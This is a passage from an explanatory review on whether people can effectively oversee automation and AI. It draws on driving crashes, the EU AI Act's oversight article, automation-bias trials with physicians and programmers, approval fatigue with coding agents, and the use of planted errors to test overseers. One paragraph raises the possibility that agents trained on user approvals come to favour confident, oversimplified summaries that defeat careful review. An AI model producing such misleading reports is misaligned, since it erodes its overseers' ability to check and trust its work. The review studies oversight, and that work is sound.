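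Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. In March 2019 the county attorney reviewing the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Drivers supervising their own cars

Vasquez had three weeks of training and was paid to watch the road, but most people who supervise automated driving are ordinary motorists using partial automation, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared partial automation with manual driving. It measured differences in standardised units, where 0.2 is small, 0.5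 medium and 0.8 large.

Drivers looked away from the road more under partial automation, with an effect size of 0.51. They also did more side tasks, such as texting, but the overall effect was only 0.28. It was 0.76 in three simulator samples and 0.11 on real roads, where it was not statistically significant. Some of the road studies followed drivers for weeks or even a year, so they deserve more weight than short simulator sessions.

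An average can still hide changes that come with experience. In one of the road studies, drivers used to partial automation did more side tasks when it was on, although the sample as a whole did not. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias in the results on side tasks, but not in the results on where drivers looked.

The difference in mental workload was 0.04, which was not significant. Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look away to relieve boredom, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that supervising the car was about as demanding as driving it. Drivers may instead have learned that the car usually drives safely when they look away.

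The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two crashes from early 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. In San Antonio, a Ford struck a car stopped on a highway and killed that car's driver. In Philadelphia, another Ford hit stationary vehicles and killed two people. The Texas television station KVIA reported that neither the Ford drivers nor the automation braked in either crash, and that the Ford driver in San Antonio was probably distracted by a navigation system.

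In March 2026 the NTSB attributed the Philadelphia crash to the driver's impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by a phone. It said the distraction stemmed from "overreliance on and misuse of" the automation. Overreliance was therefore part of the probable cause, whereas in Tempe the NTSB had mentioned complacency only among Uber's contributing failures. But a drunk driver might also have hit the stationary vehicles in an ordinary car, so this crash is weak evidence about automation.

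The NTSB called for stronger federal standards for partial automation, better systems for detecting distraction, and changes to BlueCruise to make drivers more attentive. A camera that tracks a driver's gaze could catch someone looking at a phone, as Vasquez was. It would help less with people like Manzey's students, who looked at the right information without taking it in.

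## Whether people can effectively oversee AI systems

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, as it stood in July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

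Article 14 also names automation bias. Providers must enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since teaching the students in Skitka's study about automation bias only partly reduced their errors.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each checker misses 20% of false matches (an invented figure) and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. But the software picks out people who look alike, so the same faces will often fool both checkers, and the second check will help less than this. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

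None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but lawmakers postponed them, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products.

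### Arguments that oversight rules can fail

Ben Green examined 41 laws, bills and policy documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, but an agency can avoid that restriction by having an official sign off on each decision. Fourteen relied on officials' discretion to overrule the algorithm. Seven required "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely.

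Green argues that people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for example, judged face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing defendants before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

Green also argues that ineffective oversight is itself harmful, because it reassures the public about tools that officials should improve or abandon. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing if they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score if it must not change the sentence.

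The evidence for the first claim is mixed. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He supports the second claim with court rulings and officials' statements. These show people using oversight to defend questionable tools, but not how often agencies would have rejected those tools without oversight.

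*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure that they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Early news coverage emphasised their error, although the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know.

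Elish opens her article with the Tempe crash, which only partly fits her concept. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, not Uber, but she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island because she could have watched the road. Article 14 offers some protection against scapegoating because it makes the provider responsible for designing a system that people can oversee. But a company could still blame the overseer after an accident, especially if the law required it to have one.

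In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents erodes the abilities people need to do it. A coding agent may read files, edit code and run commands for a long time, asking the user's permission for some of these steps. The user has to judge each request while following a plan that changes faster than they can read it. After many requests, users may develop approval fatigue and approve requests without examining them. They also get less practice at programming, so they become worse at judging the agent's code.

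This extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators. Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility of a feedback loop, though they did not observe one. Developers may use approvals as a sign of success when they train agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident, oversimplified summaries, which make careful review even harder.

### How often people miss AI errors

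*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

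NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger. But the trial had no group working without AI, so the gap between the two groups combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. The physicians who received three wrong recommendations also missed out on three correct ones, and might have scored lower than the other group even if they had ignored all the wrong advice.

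Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, separated these effects. They had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA and let them change their answers. In 48 cases, the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

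The researchers did not assign supporting sources at random, so harder questions may have both produced plausible sources and made physicians less confident. Even so, the result casts some doubt on the idea in Article 14 that tools for interpreting an AI system's output help people oversee it. Green had already cited experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

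Professional experience reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

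Programmers overseeing an agent also miss many errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. People fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts at these two tasks. In 34 of the other 43 attempts, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

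Most of them had tried to check the code. In 65 of the 71 tasks they went beyond the automatic checks, but often only by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One defect made the code ignore refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Testing a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. In 35 tasks people produced evidence of the defect, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant. This resembles Manzey's experiments, in which some people looked at the relevant information without taking it in.

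The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how many defects programmers miss at work. One participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Moray and Inagaki similarly argue that people may check less for good reasons.

These experiments included many AI errors because researchers need enough of them to study. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised crossover trial with pathologists, the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Twelve observations met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. That is a tenth of the AI's errors, but only about one in 440 observations. So even when people miss a large share of an AI's errors, harm can be rare if the AI is rarely wrong.

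### What approval rates can show

High approval rates are much weaker evidence of poor oversight than missed errors are. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in 2026 that users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. It cited approval fatigue as a reason to let software handle some of these decisions.

Suppose a user approves 930 of 1,000 requests and refuses the other 70, and ten of the 1,000 would cause damage. The refusals could include all ten harmful requests or none of them. The approval rate would be 93% either way, so one cannot tell from it whether the user is paying attention. Some refusals will also have nothing to do with safety, for example if the user has changed their mind about what they want.

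The same problem affects guidance, described by Green, that treats decisions as fully automated if officials agree with the algorithm too often. An official who agrees with an accurate algorithm 98% of the time may be checking every case carefully. A regulator who capped agreement below 98% would encourage that official to overrule correct recommendations.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while their approval rate stays constant, or fail to slow down when an agent's actions become more complex. Either pattern would be better evidence of fatigue, though experienced users may also become faster at recognising harmless requests. To measure missed errors, someone has to establish independently which requests were unsafe.

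### Whether using AI erodes skill

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. Harvey (2025), in *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers*, reported that experienced doctors became worse at unaided detection after using AI. The underlying study, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of the 648 after it.

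This was an observational study, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the decline. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have come to expect the AI to point out growths. Either would be a concern if the AI failed, but the remedies differ because doctors might stop waiting for the AI sooner than they could regain a lost skill.

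The study measured how well doctors worked alone, not how well they caught the AI's mistakes, so it supports only part of Mitchell and colleagues' argument. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people with more experience of AI agents were neither better nor worse at fixing hidden defects. But the experiment had only 36 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, and it didn't follow them over time.

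### Where the aviation findings apply

Automation bias carries over most clearly to AI. Physicians, radiologists and programmers all accept wrong output that they could have questioned, as pilots did. Competing tasks are also a problem. One person told Dissanayake and colleagues in an interview about scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. This resembles Vasquez's behaviour in Tempe, although missing a coding agent's error usually has smaller consequences.

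Many people who oversee AI cannot judge its output. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model explains why people fail to verify a machine's output when they could, but it does not cover people who lack the knowledge to verify it. Skitka's students could find the right answer by reading a gauge, but someone who asks an agent for a program they could not write may have nothing comparable to consult. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. One participant accepted code after running tests because they did not understand all of it, a problem that paying more attention would not have solved.

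A pilot may have seconds to take over, but a programmer can often stop an agent, read its code and undo its changes. The slow takeover that Endsley and Kiris found therefore matters less in such cases, unless the agent can delete data or send money before the user reacts. The 2014 meta-analysis gives some reason for caution about agents, because the trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failure seemed steepest when automation chose and carried out actions, as agents do.

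### When deferring to the AI is better

If all errors are equally serious, an overseer improves results only by correcting more errors than they introduce. Suppose an AI system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. An overseer who corrects 20 of its 50 mistakes but wrongly overrules 3% of its correct answers introduces 28 or 29 new errors and makes the results worse.

Similarly, CORA raised the accuracy of Chanda and colleagues' physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the results imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time. In 61 cases the physicians started with a wrong answer and failed to adopt CORA's correct one, while in only 17 cases they gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong. They would have been more accurate if they had accepted all of CORA's answers, even though that would have been complete automation bias.

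Randomised trials have found similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians with AI made better diagnoses than physicians with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. However, physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

These results seriously challenge the assumption that adding a person makes an AI system safer. But they justify deferring to the AI only where someone has tested it on similar cases and found it more accurate than the overseer. Some errors also do more harm than others. If a coding agent asks to delete a database, refusing a legitimate request may waste a few minutes, while approving a mistaken one may destroy years of work, so a person who refuses too many such requests could still be worth having. A defendant may also have good reason to want a judge who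 can be held accountable, even if an algorithm predicts reoffending more accurately.

### Designing better checks

Mitchell and colleagues propose asking for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, and letting people review related actions together. This should reduce approval fatigue, but someone must correctly decide which actions are safe to exempt. They also recommend reviewers who do not benefit from approving the output. A programmer who wants the agent to finish a task, for example, is poorly placed to be its only overseer. Finally, they recommend regular practice without AI, similar to what Bainbridge recommended for plant operators.

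They also propose having people record their own view before seeing the AI's. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this but still abandoned 15 of 23 right answers when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong one. Recording an answer first may reduce such errors, but it does not eliminate them.

Planting deliberate errors in an AI system's output looks more promising. In Manzey's study, students checked more carefully after an early failure, and the benefit lasted for the whole session. Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that it can fade sooner. People fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This is weak evidence because only six people contributed to the second figure. The success rate for hidden defects also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second,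 after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed, though practice may explain some of the gain.

Planted errors also measure how many errors an overseer catches, which approval rates cannot. They need to resemble the AI's real mistakes, and someone has to remove any that the overseer misses before they cause harm. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge employees' performance rather than to improve oversight.

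Regulators could ask for this kind of evidence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to test compliance with Article 14, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button and a warning about automation bias, but it takes an experiment to find out whether overseers catch errors and how many correct outputs they overrule. If overseers do more harm than good, another warning is unlikely to help much, and Green's recommendation to improve the algorithm or stop using it becomes more persuasive. Where the AI is more accurate than its overseers, the organisation may do better to have people audit samples and investigate failures instead of checking each output.
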